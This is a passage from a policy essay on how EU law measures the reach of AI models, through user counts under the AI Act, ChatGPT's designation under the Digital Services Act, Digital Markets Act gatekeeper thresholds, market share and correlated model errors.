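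They propose making hosts report for several months before the regulator fixes the thresholds. That seems sensible, but it requires a legal duty to report, and they deliberately leave open whether the AI Act allows one. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to the companies that provide the models, which most app makers do not. The Commission can demand information from OpenAI about its GPT models, but it would probably need another legal basis, or voluntary cooperation, to get monthly figures from the maker of the Spanish-learning app.

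The regulator would also largely have to trust the hosts' figures. A company has a reason to give investors a high number and the regulator a low one. Comparing the two might at least reveal the most obvious cheating, provided that both cover the same product, region and period.

### Counting Lark's users

Suppose 30 million people in the EU use Lark in its maker's own chatbot in a given month. A cloud company also offers the model through an API to 3,000 customers. One customer is a homework app with 8 million users, of whom 5 million also use the chatbot. Another 2,000 customers run small apps with 4,000 users each, and none of those people use Lark anywhere else. The other 999 are developers who use the API alone for their own work.

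The regulator has set the reporting threshold at 5,000 users of any general-purpose model. The cloud company is above it because it has another 50,000 customers for other models. The small apps run only on Lark, so each is below it. Everyone in the example sends enough requests to count as a user.

| Where people use Lark | People | Users reported |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's chatbot | 30,000,000 | 30,000,000 |
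| The cloud API | 999 | 3,000 |
| The homework app | 8,000,000, including 5,000,000 who also use the chatbot | 8,000,000 |
| 2,000 small apps | 8,000,000 | 0 |
| **Total** | **41,000,999 different people** | **38,003,000** |

The total counts 5 million people twice, once in the chatbot and once in the homework app. It also includes 2,001 API accounts that run apps and are not people. It misses 8 million people because every small app is below the reporting threshold. The total is about 7% too low, and the gap is that small only because the two large errors partly cancel. Lark would stay below a trigger threshold of 40 million even though 41 million people use the model.

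Without the report from the homework app, the total would be 30,003,000, about 11 million too low. Lark's maker knows even less, since it sees only the users of its own chatbot and perhaps what it bills the cloud company. It is also unclear whether Annex XIII would count the homework app's pupils, because they registered with the app, not with the model's provider.

Röttger and colleagues recognise that their method counts some people twice but expect the effect to be negligible. They are right about the API accounts, which hardly change the total. But they offer no data on how many people use the same model through several hosts, a group that could become large. Someone who uses Lark in a chatbot, an email program, a phone assistant and a homework app would count as four people.

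To remove the duplicates exactly, the hosts would have to share names or email addresses, which is a lot of personal data to collect for one statistic. A survey could estimate the overlap more easily by asking people which of these apps they used last month. Respondents wouldn't need to know that the apps all run on Lark.

### Objections to counting users

In its 2023 paper *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google called the number of users a "poor signifier and unstable measure" of risk, partly because nobody knows the number until after release. This objection is decisive for dangerous capabilities, such as those of the hypothetical frontier model with no users, but weaker for harms that build up slowly, such as political bias.

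Providers can sometimes predict how many people will use a model. A start-up may not know how popular its first chatbot will be, but a company that replaces the model in a chatbot with 30 million users can make a decent forecast. Recital 111 refers to the number of users a model "may affect", which leaves room for such forecasts. A regulator that waited for several months of data might be late, since IT之家 reported that ChatGPT added 200 million weekly users in two months.

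**User numbers go up and down.** A homework app loses most of its pupils every summer, and a model near the threshold could enter the upper tier in June and leave in July. A regulator can mostly solve this by averaging over several months, or by setting the exit threshold lower than the entry threshold. Under the current AI Act, a provider might instead carry the heavier duties long after its user numbers had fallen, because it has to wait six months after designation before it can ask for a reassessment.

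**New versions split the user count.** Röttger and colleagues would count the users of each version separately. If Lark's chatbot had 16 million people on the newest version, 10 million on the previous one and 4 million on an old one, no version would reach a threshold of 20 million. The European Commission's guidelines offer a fairly good solution, which is to treat everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. Lark would then have 30 million users.

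That approach works only until the provider starts a new pre-training run, because the successor is a new model and its user count begins at zero. The successor may overtake the old model within days if the provider moves all its users to it, but any designation would still apply to the old model. A regulator could avoid this by counting the chatbot's users and applying the duties to whichever model the chatbot uses, but that would require a change in the law.

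A chatbot may also run on several models at once, such as a large one for paying customers and a small one for everyone else. If ChatGPT worked this way, the small model would have about eleven-twelfths of the users, based on the figures in DoNews. The model with the most users could therefore be one of the company's less capable ones. The guidelines mention distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it is unclear whether the users of a small model distilled from the large one would be counted separately.

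**Copies of open-weight models are hard to track.** Anyone can run one on their own hardware, and the developer may never know. Röttger and colleagues ignore people who run a copy only for themselves, because they expect this group to be too small to matter for a threshold in the millions. A company that offers a copy to the public or to its staff would have to report like any other host, so the regulator might learn more about the model's reach than its developer does.

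Stanford CRFM proposed that app developers declare which models they build on, and compared these declarations to citations in science. Nobody can see who reads a scientific paper, but Google Scholar can count its citations. With a list of the apps that use an open model, the regulator could ask the developers of the larger apps for user numbers. The regulator would still miss a host that renames its copy of the model and does not declare it.

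A user threshold may also be unfair to the developer of an open model, because other companies' success with the model could subject the developer to heavier duties. The developer cannot close accounts or withdraw copies to get back below the threshold. A regulator could reasonably consider this when deciding whether to designate the model, but it would be odd to ignore an open model that 50 million people use.

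**One person may run many agents.** A lawyer might have fifty AI agents searching case law, sending emails and filling in forms all day. The agents send thousands of requests, but the lawyer counts as one user. If each agent has its own account, the lawyer may count as fifty. Raising the minimum amount of use needed to count as a user does not help, because busy agents exceed almost any minimum.

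Counting the lawyer once is correct for measuring how many people a model influences through conversation, but misleading for measuring how the agents affect everyone else. Someone who only receives an email from one of these agents is outside the definition of reach, although someone who replies and gets an automatic answer has arguably interacted with the model.

Counting total requests would show heavy use by agents, but not whether that use was harmful. Annex XIII also has a separate criterion for autonomy and tools, and the European Commission says these factors can be decisive when it designates a model of the kind that typically underlies agents. Using this criterion is probably better than trying to convert agents into a number of people.

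**A model with few users may matter more than one with millions.** Google argued that a model with few users could have large consequences if they made decisions in critical sectors, while millions of people might use another model for trivial tasks. It added that people with bad intentions will look for a tool that suits them whether or not it is popular. Both points are true, and the power-grid model used by forty operators is a good example of the first.

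But the argument shows only that the number of users should not be the sole criterion. Google itself accepted that known risks might be more likely to cause harm as more people use a system. People who mostly use a chatbot for trivial tasks may still ask it how to vote or whether a vaccine is safe, so a large audience is a reason to examine the answers.

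## How the Digital Services Act uses user numbers, and the case of ChatGPT

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 already imposes heavier duties on services with large audiences. The Act covers companies that carry or store other people's content online, such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, making it the first AI chatbot subject to these rules (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*).

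### From a user count to a set of duties

The threshold of 45 million users is about a tenth of the EU's population. Under Article 33, which legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines* reproduces, the Commission must reset the figure to 10% of the population whenever the population has changed by at least 5%. The tax brackets that Bommasani described move in a similar way. A similar formula would be harder to write for training compute, because companies often keep their compute secret, whereas the EU's population is public.

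Companies must publish their average user numbers at least every six months, and the Commission normally relies on those figures. It can also demand more information or use other information it has, in which case the company gets ten working days to respond. Refusing to publish a number does not protect a company from designation. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) points out that the Commission lists the companies' figures without endorsing how they calculated them. The system therefore depends on the companies' honesty, much as the Joint Research Centre's proposal would.

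The Commission must designate any platform or search engine that reaches the threshold, although Article 33 sets no deadline for the decision. The Commission doesn't make an overall assessment like the one in Annex XIII of the AI Act, and a company can't avoid designation by proving that its service is harmless.

The heavier duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company. By then the company must have assessed the systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of its service. It must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Under Article 34, the assessment must cover "the dissemination of illegal content" and risks related to fundamental rights (including media pluralism and non-discrimination), "civic discourse and electoral processes, and public security", and a final category that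 includes gender-based violence, public health, minors and mental well-being.

The company must then reduce the risks it has found, for example by redesigning part of the service or changing its algorithms. At least once a year it must pay for an independent audit, which gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything but "positive", the company has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. Companies choose their own auditors (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). To limit this conflict of interest, the Act bans fees that depend on the result and makes companies change auditors after ten years.

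Outside researchers can check some of this themselves. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two kinds of access. Vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks or the company's efforts to reduce them. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service. Public data is less useful for studying a chatbot than a social network, because most conversations with a chatbot are private. Vetted access has started slowly. In Germany, applicants had withdrawn six of the eight requests that the national regulator received by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land.

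A service leaves the tier only after a full year below the threshold, and its duties under the tier end four months after the Commission notifies it of the decision to remove it. The Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, an adult webcam site, under this rule in May 2025. If models had a user threshold, a one-year rule would deal fairly well with fluctuating user numbers, since a homework app would not leave the tier every summer when fewer students use it.

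### Ten months from the figure to the decision

OpenAI has published user numbers for ChatGPT search since the feature was new. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives the first two figures, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest, which covers the six months to September 2026.

| End of reporting period | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Multiple of the threshold |
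|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | 0.2 |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 |

A six-month average lags behind a service that grows this fast. ChatGPT search had probably passed 45 million users in a single month by March 2025, but its average for that half-year was still slightly below the threshold. The first published figure above the threshold came on 22 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. The Commission replied that it was assessing the information and that large AI models could fall under the Act if a company integrated them into a service the Commission had already designated.

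This was a cautious answer, given that the figure was nearly three times the threshold. The Commission hoped to finish in the first quarter of 2026, according to a later Agence Europe report, *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, but it missed that date. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told reporters that language models might be within the Act's scope, but only on a "case-by-case basis", according to The News' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act*. The Commission was still undecided when OpenAI published its user figure of about 159 million in late April, according to Brandstätter (2026), *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*. By 30 July it planned to act as soon as August, according to Stan (2026), *ChatGPT, Roblox set for the EU's strictest platform rules*.

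The designation came ten months after OpenAI first reported a user number above the threshold, and with the four months allowed for compliance, more than fourteen months will pass before the obligations apply. Any penalty would take much longer. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. On the same schedule, a first fine for OpenAI would come in the summer of 2028, almost three years after it reported 120.4 million users.

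### Is a service that composes answers a search engine?

The user count of 120.4 million was well above the 45 million threshold. The case took the Commission ten months because the legal category was harder to settle. The Act defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people enter queries to search "in principle, all websites", and that returns results "in any format" in which they can find the information. Google Search clearly fits this definition. If someone asks whether they can vote by post, it returns a list of pages that other people wrote. ChatGPT reads some of those pages and writes a paragraph with links, and the paragraph can be wrong even if every page is right.

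Joan Barata, a law professor in Porto, called the prospect of ChatGPT's designation under the Act "a bit surprising" in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*. The Act divides intermediary services into those that transmit other people's information, those that store it temporarily to speed up transmission, and those that host it. Barata doubted that ChatGPT fitted any of these categories. He also pointed out that a social network can write down its content rules and enforce them post by post, whereas a chatbot's rules are partly built into it through its design and training.

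Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues for designating ChatGPT. The Act's definition of a search engine allows results in any format, so a written answer can count as well as a list of links. The article also argues that the Act regulates according to risk, and that a service that replaces search engines should not be exempt because it works differently. The Commission had already taken a "functional approach" to another of the Act's definitions in December 2025, when it fined the social network X €120 million.

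The "any format" argument seems sound, but it doesn't answer Barata's first objection, because a search engine must also be an intermediary service. Verfassungsblog replies that ChatGPT hosts information because it stores users' feedback. This is rather unconvincing, since many websites store something about their visitors. A better reply is that the Act also doesn't make clear which of the three kinds of intermediary service an ordinary search engine is. The Commission designated Google Search and Bing anyway, so the same uncertainty is a weak reason to exclude ChatGPT.

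OpenAI was also poorly placed to object, because both the Commission and OpenAI, in its own transparency reports, had treated ChatGPT as subject to the ordinary duties of search engines since 2024, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. Olaizola Rosenblat adds that the company did not contest the label, and it does not appear to have challenged the designation in court since then. The question therefore remains open for the next chatbot company, which may contest the label. That company would have a financial reason to do so. Verfassungsblog cites estimates of the compliance cost for one large platform that range from $150 million to €260 million, the latter per year. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the maximum for general-purpose models under the AI Act.

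### The search feature or the whole chatbot

The figure that led to the designation includes only people who used what OpenAI calls "our online search features", but the Commission designated ChatGPT by name. Its press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, describes ChatGPT as "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". The Commission also said it would gain powers to investigate the functions behind the service and, "where applicable, any related system".

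The designation is best read as covering ChatGPT as a product, but in its capacity as a search engine. This leaves room for dispute about answers that ChatGPT composes without searching the web. MLex reported that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers had asked the Commission whether search and chat were one service or two, and whether two services would leave a gap in the rules. Some companies treat them as two. DuckDuckGo's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)* lists about 22.2 million monthly EU users for the company's search engine and, separately, about 0.6 million for its AI chat service.

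Earlier designations offer some support for a narrow reading. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messages. WhatsApp entered the tier in January 2026 because Channels, its feature for broadcasting to the public, had 51.7 million users. But a WhatsApp user can easily tell a public channel from a private chat, whereas ChatGPT users no longer have to select a search mode because the software automatically searches the web when a question seems to need it.

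ChatGPT might search the web to answer one question about pension reform and answer the next using only what the model learned in training. On the narrow reading, OpenAI would have to assess the risks of the first answer but not the second. That would seem odd to the person reading them, and OpenAI could reduce its duties by making ChatGPT search less often. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" under Article 34, which would avoid both problems. Their argument is convincing when both kinds of answer appear in the same conversation, but less so when someone only ever asks for help with a cover letter. The Commission has not explained how far "related system" would extend.

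Reports also differ on when OpenAI must comply. Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026) gives the end of November, PPC Land gives the end of December, and the European Commission says "by January 2027". Four months from 31 August is the end of December, so the last two agree and the first appears to be a miscount. As of early December 2026, the heavier duties have not yet started.

### Duties written for feeds and lists

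Some of the duties will be awkward to apply to a conversation. Under Article 38, a designated service that uses recommender systems must offer at least one option that is not based on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to assess someone's interests or behaviour. A social network can do this by showing posts in chronological order. For ChatGPT, Olaizola Rosenblat suggests that letting users switch off the memory that carries over between conversations might be enough. But within one long conversation a person may mention their job, their illness and their politics, and ChatGPT uses all of it in later answers, so it is unclear what an answer without profiling would look like at that point.

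Advertising raises a similar problem. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 markets on 24 August 2026, a week before the designation. It will have to publish a searchable collection of them, including the main criteria for any that target particular groups of people. Advertisers give OpenAI "context hints" about the conversations in which they want their advertisements to appear. If OpenAI published these hints, anyone could see whether a company had asked to advertise beside conversations about symptoms of depression. OpenAI might argue that it doesn't have to publish them because a hint selects a topic rather than a group of people, which is an arguable reading of the Act.

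The risk assessment seems to fit ChatGPT better, because it doesn't assume a feed or a list of links. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect it to cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, including how this affects news publishers whose articles it summarises. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to study the same question for Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results. The assessment may also cover the underlying model. If OpenAI replaced the GPT model in ChatGPT with a very different one, that could well count as a new function with a critical impact on the risks, which OpenAI would have to assess before launch.

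### A threshold for services

The designation applies to ChatGPT whichever GPT model OpenAI uses in it, so new versions and mixtures of models don't complicate the count as they would if users were counted for each model. The regulator also doesn't need reports from hundreds of app makers.

The disadvantage is that the threshold ignores a model's use in other services. OpenAI's risk assessment for ChatGPT need not mention pupils who use the Spanish-learning app. If Lark spread to ten apps with 20 million users each, it could reach a large part of the EU's population without any of them being designated.

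Even a single very popular app might escape the heavier duties. Suppose Lark's own chatbot grew to 60 million monthly users but never searched the web. It would not be a search engine, and it would hardly be an online platform, because platforms spread their users' content to the public and Lark's conversations are private. The Commission would therefore have no category for it, even though it had enough users. ChatGPT entered the tier because OpenAI had added web search, partly to correct the chatbot's errors about current events, so the law may place heavier duties on the more reliable of two equally popular chatbots.

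A chatbot inside a service that the Commission has already designated is easier to deal with. X was a very large online platform before it offered the chatbot Grok, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems. It did not have to decide whether Grok was a search engine or count Grok's users. A much smaller chatbot could come under the Act in the same way, which makes its host's audience more important than its own. (ChatGPT's new status might also bring OpenAI closer to designation as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, a possibility that Vermeulen and Lemoine raise.)

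### Where the two laws meet

ChatGPT is now a designated search engine that runs on general-purpose AI models, so OpenAI has duties under both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. According to Recital 118 of the AI Act, a model embedded in a designated platform or search engine is subject to the Digital Services Act's risk-management rules. The AI Act's corresponding duties should then count as fulfilled, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover.

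This could mean that OpenAI, having properly assessed how ChatGPT's answers affect elections, would not have to repeat the assessment for the GPT model behind them. The presumption helps much less with other duties. Article 34 refers to public security, which might cover a model that helps people make weapons, but probably not the protection of the model's weights against theft. A risk assessment under the Digital Services Act is also specific to one service, while the same GPT model runs in many apps. It would make little sense for an assessment of ChatGPT to settle the risks of all of them, and since the presumption appears only in a recital, the Commission has good grounds for reading it narrowly.

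The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office exclusive competence over most AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same corporate group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. According to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Office's authority also covers AI systems that are, or are part of, a designated platform or search engine. Exceptions include systems used by police forces, border authorities and courts. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The Commission designated ChatGPT about four weeks later.

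ChatGPT meets both conditions. OpenAI made both the model and the chatbot, so the designation did little to change who supervises ChatGPT under the AI Act. The second condition matters more when one company makes the model and another builds the assistant. If Reddit, which the Commission designated on the same day as ChatGPT, built an assistant on another company's model, the AI Office would supervise the assistant because Reddit is a very large platform. National authorities would normally supervise the same assistant on a small forum.

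In *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*, which discusses the proposal behind the amendments, Taylor Wessing predicted that they would let the Commission use its powers under the two laws consistently. That should be easier now that the Commission holds both sets of powers, although under the Digital Services Act it works with the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin. But the amendments did not align the two laws' meanings of systemic risk, so political bias in ChatGPT's answers could still count as a systemic risk under one law but not the other.

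## Market reach: business users, turnover and market share

The Digital Services Act counts the people who use a service. Other rules and proposals measure a product's market position by the number of businesses that rely on it, the company's turnover or the product's share of all use.

### Reach, share, power and dependence

Market share and number of users can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose 3 million people in the EU use AI models for bookkeeping, and 60% of them (1.8 million) use a model called Tally. Another 300 million people use general chatbots, and 15% of them (45 million) use a model called Brook.

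| | Tally | Brook |
|---|---|---|
| People using this kind of product | 3 million | 300 million |
| Market share | 60% | 15% |
| Absolute reach | 1.8 million | 45 million |

Tally has four times Brook's market share, but Brook has 25 times as many users.

Market power is a company's ability to raise prices or worsen its terms without losing many customers. A large market share is evidence of it, and EU courts normally treat a share of 50% or more as a sign of dominance. But even with a large share, Tally's maker would have little freedom to charge more if bookkeepers could switch to a rival model in an afternoon.

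Dependence is how much a business would lose if it could no longer use the model. A firm that has built its accounting software around Tally might need months to replace it, while most of Brook's users could switch to another chatbot the same day. The forty grid operators are an extreme case of high dependence with very little reach.

People often conflate these notions. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance did so in 2023, when it aimed its proposal at dominant models but chose thresholds that don't measure dominance. Brook could exceed all of them with a 15% market share.

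### What 10,000 business users prove

Point (f) of Annex XIII, as reproduced by Prighter, presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market once its provider has made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That is a low threshold, equal to about one in 3,000 of the EU's more than 30 million enterprises.

A popular API would almost certainly pass the threshold of 10,000 EU business users immediately. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, said in September 2025 that it had more than 300,000 business customers worldwide. If only one in thirty was in the EU, it had more than 10,000 there. The threshold may separate widely sold models from obscure ones, but the regulator can't use it to judge which of the well-known models matters most.

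Passing the business-user threshold has little effect on a provider, since it settles only one of the seven criteria for designation and creates no duty to notify the Commission. The annex doesn't mention rebuttal, but a provider could presumably argue that the other criteria weigh against designation.

The wording causes trouble as well:

- **"Made available to"** doesn't require anyone to use the model. Lark has 4,000 registered business users in the EU, but if a cloud company added it to a catalogue open to 50,000 European businesses, Lark might pass the same day without a single new customer.
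- **"Registered"** leaves out companies that download an open-weight model and run it themselves. A model in use at 50,000 firms could have no registered business users at all.
- **"Business user"** has no definition in the AI Act. The Spanish presidency meant developers who build on a system. A broader reading would include every dentist who writes letters with a chatbot.

The count also treats all businesses alike. The maker of the Spanish-learning app is one business user, and so is a national bank.

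### The gatekeeper test

The same number appears in the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), which regulates companies that control how other businesses reach their customers. A company becomes a gatekeeper if it meets three requirements, and the act presumes each of them from figures:

| Requirement | Figures that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| A significant impact on the internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; and the same service in at least three member states |
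| A service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach end users | At least 45 million monthly active end users and 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| An entrenched and durable position | Both user figures reached in each of the last three financial years |

A company that passes every threshold must notify the Commission within two months. The Commission then has 45 working days from receiving complete information to designate the company, which must comply within six months of designation. Having 10,000 business users is only a small part of this demanding test, but in Annex XIII the same number is enough to establish high market impact, with no requirement for turnover, end users or duration.

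A company can argue that, exceptionally, its service doesn't meet the requirements despite passing the thresholds. If its arguments do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions that the thresholds create, the European Commission can reject them without a full investigation. Google's parent company Alphabet and Microsoft succeeded with Gmail and Outlook.com. The Commission accepted that both services rest on open standards and, despite their very large reach, are not important gateways for businesses. A shop can email a Gmail user from any provider, so it doesn't depend on Google to reach that person.

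None of the thresholds measures market share. The act uses absolute numbers, which a company can calculate without knowing anything about its rivals.

How it counts business users depends on the service:

| Service | An active business user in the EU is |
|---|---|
| Search engine | A business whose website was in the search index during the year |
| Virtual assistant | A developer who offered an application for the assistant, or a way to reach an existing application through it |
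| Cloud computing | A business that provided cloud services hosted on the company's infrastructure |

Any search engine that covers the web will immediately have more than 10,000 business users, because businesses don't have to do anything to be counted. A virtual assistant reaches that number only if thousands of developers build for it. ChatGPT could therefore meet the business-user threshold as a search engine but not as a virtual assistant.

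The three-year rule is the main obstacle to designating ChatGPT as a gatekeeper, which Vermeulen and Lemoine consider possible. OpenAI probably meets the market-value threshold, since investors valued it at $500 billion in October 2025. But its reported user numbers for ChatGPT search first exceeded 45 million that year, so it can't complete three qualifying years before the end of 2027.

The Commission can also designate a company that falls below the thresholds if an investigation finds that it meets the three underlying requirements. Among other things, the Commission may consider network effects, data advantages and how hard it is for users to switch, which come much closer to measuring dependence than the thresholds do.

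### Should the Digital Markets Act cover AI services?

Generative AI is not among the ten kinds of "core platform service" that the act covers. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) points out in a white paper that a company offering only AI can't become a gatekeeper, however important it is, unless its product fits an existing category such as search engines or virtual assistants.

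The European Commission asked for views on this in 2025 and reports that the answers fell into three groups. Many respondents wanted firmer enforcement of the existing rules, including designation of the large cloud services. Many others wanted to change the act, for instance by adding a category for AI models and chatbots. A smaller group, which included gatekeepers, argued that competition in AI was strong and that intervention would be premature.

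The Commission largely agreed with the first group. Its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (European Commission, 2026), published in April, concluded that the act did not need amending. The Commission would examine whether some AI services were virtual assistants, and could use competition law against new practices outside the act. By then, no company had notified it of a virtual assistant that met the thresholds. A European Parliament resolution (2026) also describes generative AI and AI assistants as significantly reshaping competition and market structures.

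The virtual-assistant category would cover some chatbots but not others. Under the act, the software must respond to requests by giving access to other services or controlling connected devices. A chatbot that books a restaurant table seems to fit, but one that only suggests a restaurant probably doesn't. A model that other companies use through an API is even harder to classify, because its end users may never deal with the model's provider.

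Cloud computing raises a similar difficulty. On 8 December 2026 the Commission designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as the first cloud gatekeepers, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026). Neither service meets the usual size thresholds, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU competition chief promises more DMA and antitrust investigations*. They are the two largest cloud services in the EU, but the act's method of counting business users seems to leave out customers such as an online shop that merely runs its website on Amazon's servers, because the shop doesn't provide cloud services to anyone.

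In June 2026, the European Commission based its preliminary position on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services partly on the companies' turnover, investment and leading market positions, along with lock-in and high switching costs (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). It also said the companies' AI tools and partnerships had become a "decisive factor" when businesses chose a cloud provider.

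ICLE's *Clouded Judgment* objects that the Commission confused gatekeeping with size in its preliminary position. The criticism is fair for turnover and investment, but not for switching costs, which a small supplier can also impose. Manganelli (2026) makes a better objection in *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, arguing that the act is based on a two-sided platform, while cloud markets work like a vertical pipeline. Amazon's marketplace brings shops and customers together, which its cloud service does not do. Manganelli still thinks designation is possible through the qualitative route.

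The same reasoning might one day apply to a company that sells access to a model. If thousands of app makers could not leave Lark without rebuilding their products, the Commission could rely on that dependence even if Lark had few measurable end users. The Commission would still need to fit Lark into one of the ten categories.

The duties that come with designation would do little about a model's mistakes. Amazon and Microsoft must make it easier to move data and switch between software services on their clouds, according to Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud Markets*. A separate investigation into whether the act's duties suit cloud computing is still open.

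The Digital Markets Act already affects AI through companies that are gatekeepers for other services. In July 2026 the Commission told Google to give competing AI assistants access to Android and to let its rivals use its search data (Stan, 2026, *EU forces Google to open Android under Digital Markets Act*). The Commission did not have to decide whether Google's own assistant was a gatekeeper service.

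### Why market share might matter for systemic risk

The best argument for measuring market share concerns shared errors rather than prices. When many decisions depend on one model, its errors affect all of them together, and people can't escape an error by going elsewhere.

Suppose five employers each use AI to screen applications, and each system wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the five systems make their mistakes independently, the chance that all of them reject the same qualified person, leaving that person with no interviews, is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. If all five employers use the same model in the same way, the chance is one in ten, even though the average number of wrongful rejections per person is 0.5 in both cases.

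Researchers call the shared use of one algorithm *algorithmic monoculture*, and the tendency for the same people to get the same result everywhere *outcome homogenisation*. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that a shared algorithm can make hiring worse overall even when it is more accurate than each employer's own judgement. If two employers use the same ranking, the second to hire takes the next name on the list. A separate ranking might be less accurate, but it would add new information and could find a good candidate the shared algorithm had missed.

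In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) propose measuring homogenisation by dividing the observed rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. In the hiring example, the result is 10,000. Their experiments support part of the theory. Systems that shared training data reliably produced more homogeneous outcomes, but the results for systems built on the same foundation model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it. The five employers might therefore get fairly different results from the same model if each trained it further on its own records.

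Market shares give a rough idea of how often decisions depend on the same model. If four models make all screening decisions, with shares of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the chance that two randomly chosen decisions come from the same model is

0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.42

With four equal market shares, the sum of the squared shares would be 0.25. Competition authorities use this sum, usually multiplied by 10,000, to measure concentration, and call it the Herfindahl–Hirschman index.

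Market share also affects how easily others can replace a model that fails or disappears. If Tally shut down, rivals that now do 40% of the work would have to do all of it, two and a half times as much as before. If Brook shut down, its rivals would need to do only about 18% more. Measured by users, Brook's failure would be the greater problem, and it would inconvenience more people, but they would probably find a substitute sooner.

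But models from different providers can still make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their providers and architectures differed.

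This is good evidence that correlated errors exist, though answering a leaderboard question is very different from making a decision about someone's job. It is also a problem for a threshold based on market share. Ten leading models with 10% of a market each would look harmless by that measure, but they could still reject many of the same people.

### Objections to market share

Market share depends on how the regulator defines the market. If it decided that Tally competes with general chatbots as well as bookkeeping tools, Tally's 1.8 million users would be about 0.6% of the wider market. To define a market, competition lawyers usually ask whether enough customers would switch to make a 5–10% price rise unprofitable. This test is hard to apply to a free chatbot. The regulator can ask about a fall in quality instead, but quality is harder to measure than price. A model with many uses may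 also need a separate market share for each, such as translation, programming and medical questions.

A model with a small market share can still have millions of users. Brook has only a 15% share, but a serious error in its answers about medicine could affect 45 million users. A dangerous model has no market share before its developer releases it.

A provider can't calculate its own market share because it knows its own sales and users but not its rivals'. A duty to notify the Commission at a 40% market share, for example, would require companies to guess. A provider could also cross the threshold without gaining any users if a competitor went bankrupt.

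Competition law can address concentration by blocking a merger or punishing a dominant company for excluding rivals, and the Digital Markets Act can make switching easier. These tools suit market power better than the AI Act does, because testing Tally for dangerous capabilities won't give bookkeepers another supplier. This objection to a market-reach threshold is convincing if the aim is to reduce concentration, but weaker if the aim is to limit the damage while concentration lasts, since a competition authority doesn't normally check whether the leading model rejects the same applicants at every company.

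Together, these objections make a strong case against using a fixed market share as the threshold for a tier. The case is weaker against treating market share as one piece of evidence among several, as banking supervisors do.

### How supervisors score banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and bank supervisors, has a method for finding banks whose failure would damage the world's financial system. It estimates how much harm a failure would do, and leaves aside how likely the bank is to fail. The method has five categories, each with a fifth of the weight:

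- **Size:** the bank's total exposures.
- **Interconnectedness:** what it owes to other financial institutions and what they owe to it, as well as the securities it has issued.
- **Substitutability:** services that others would struggle to take over, such as payments and holding securities for clients.
- **Complexity:** for example, its derivatives and assets that are hard to value.
- **Cross-border activity:** its claims and liabilities in other countries.

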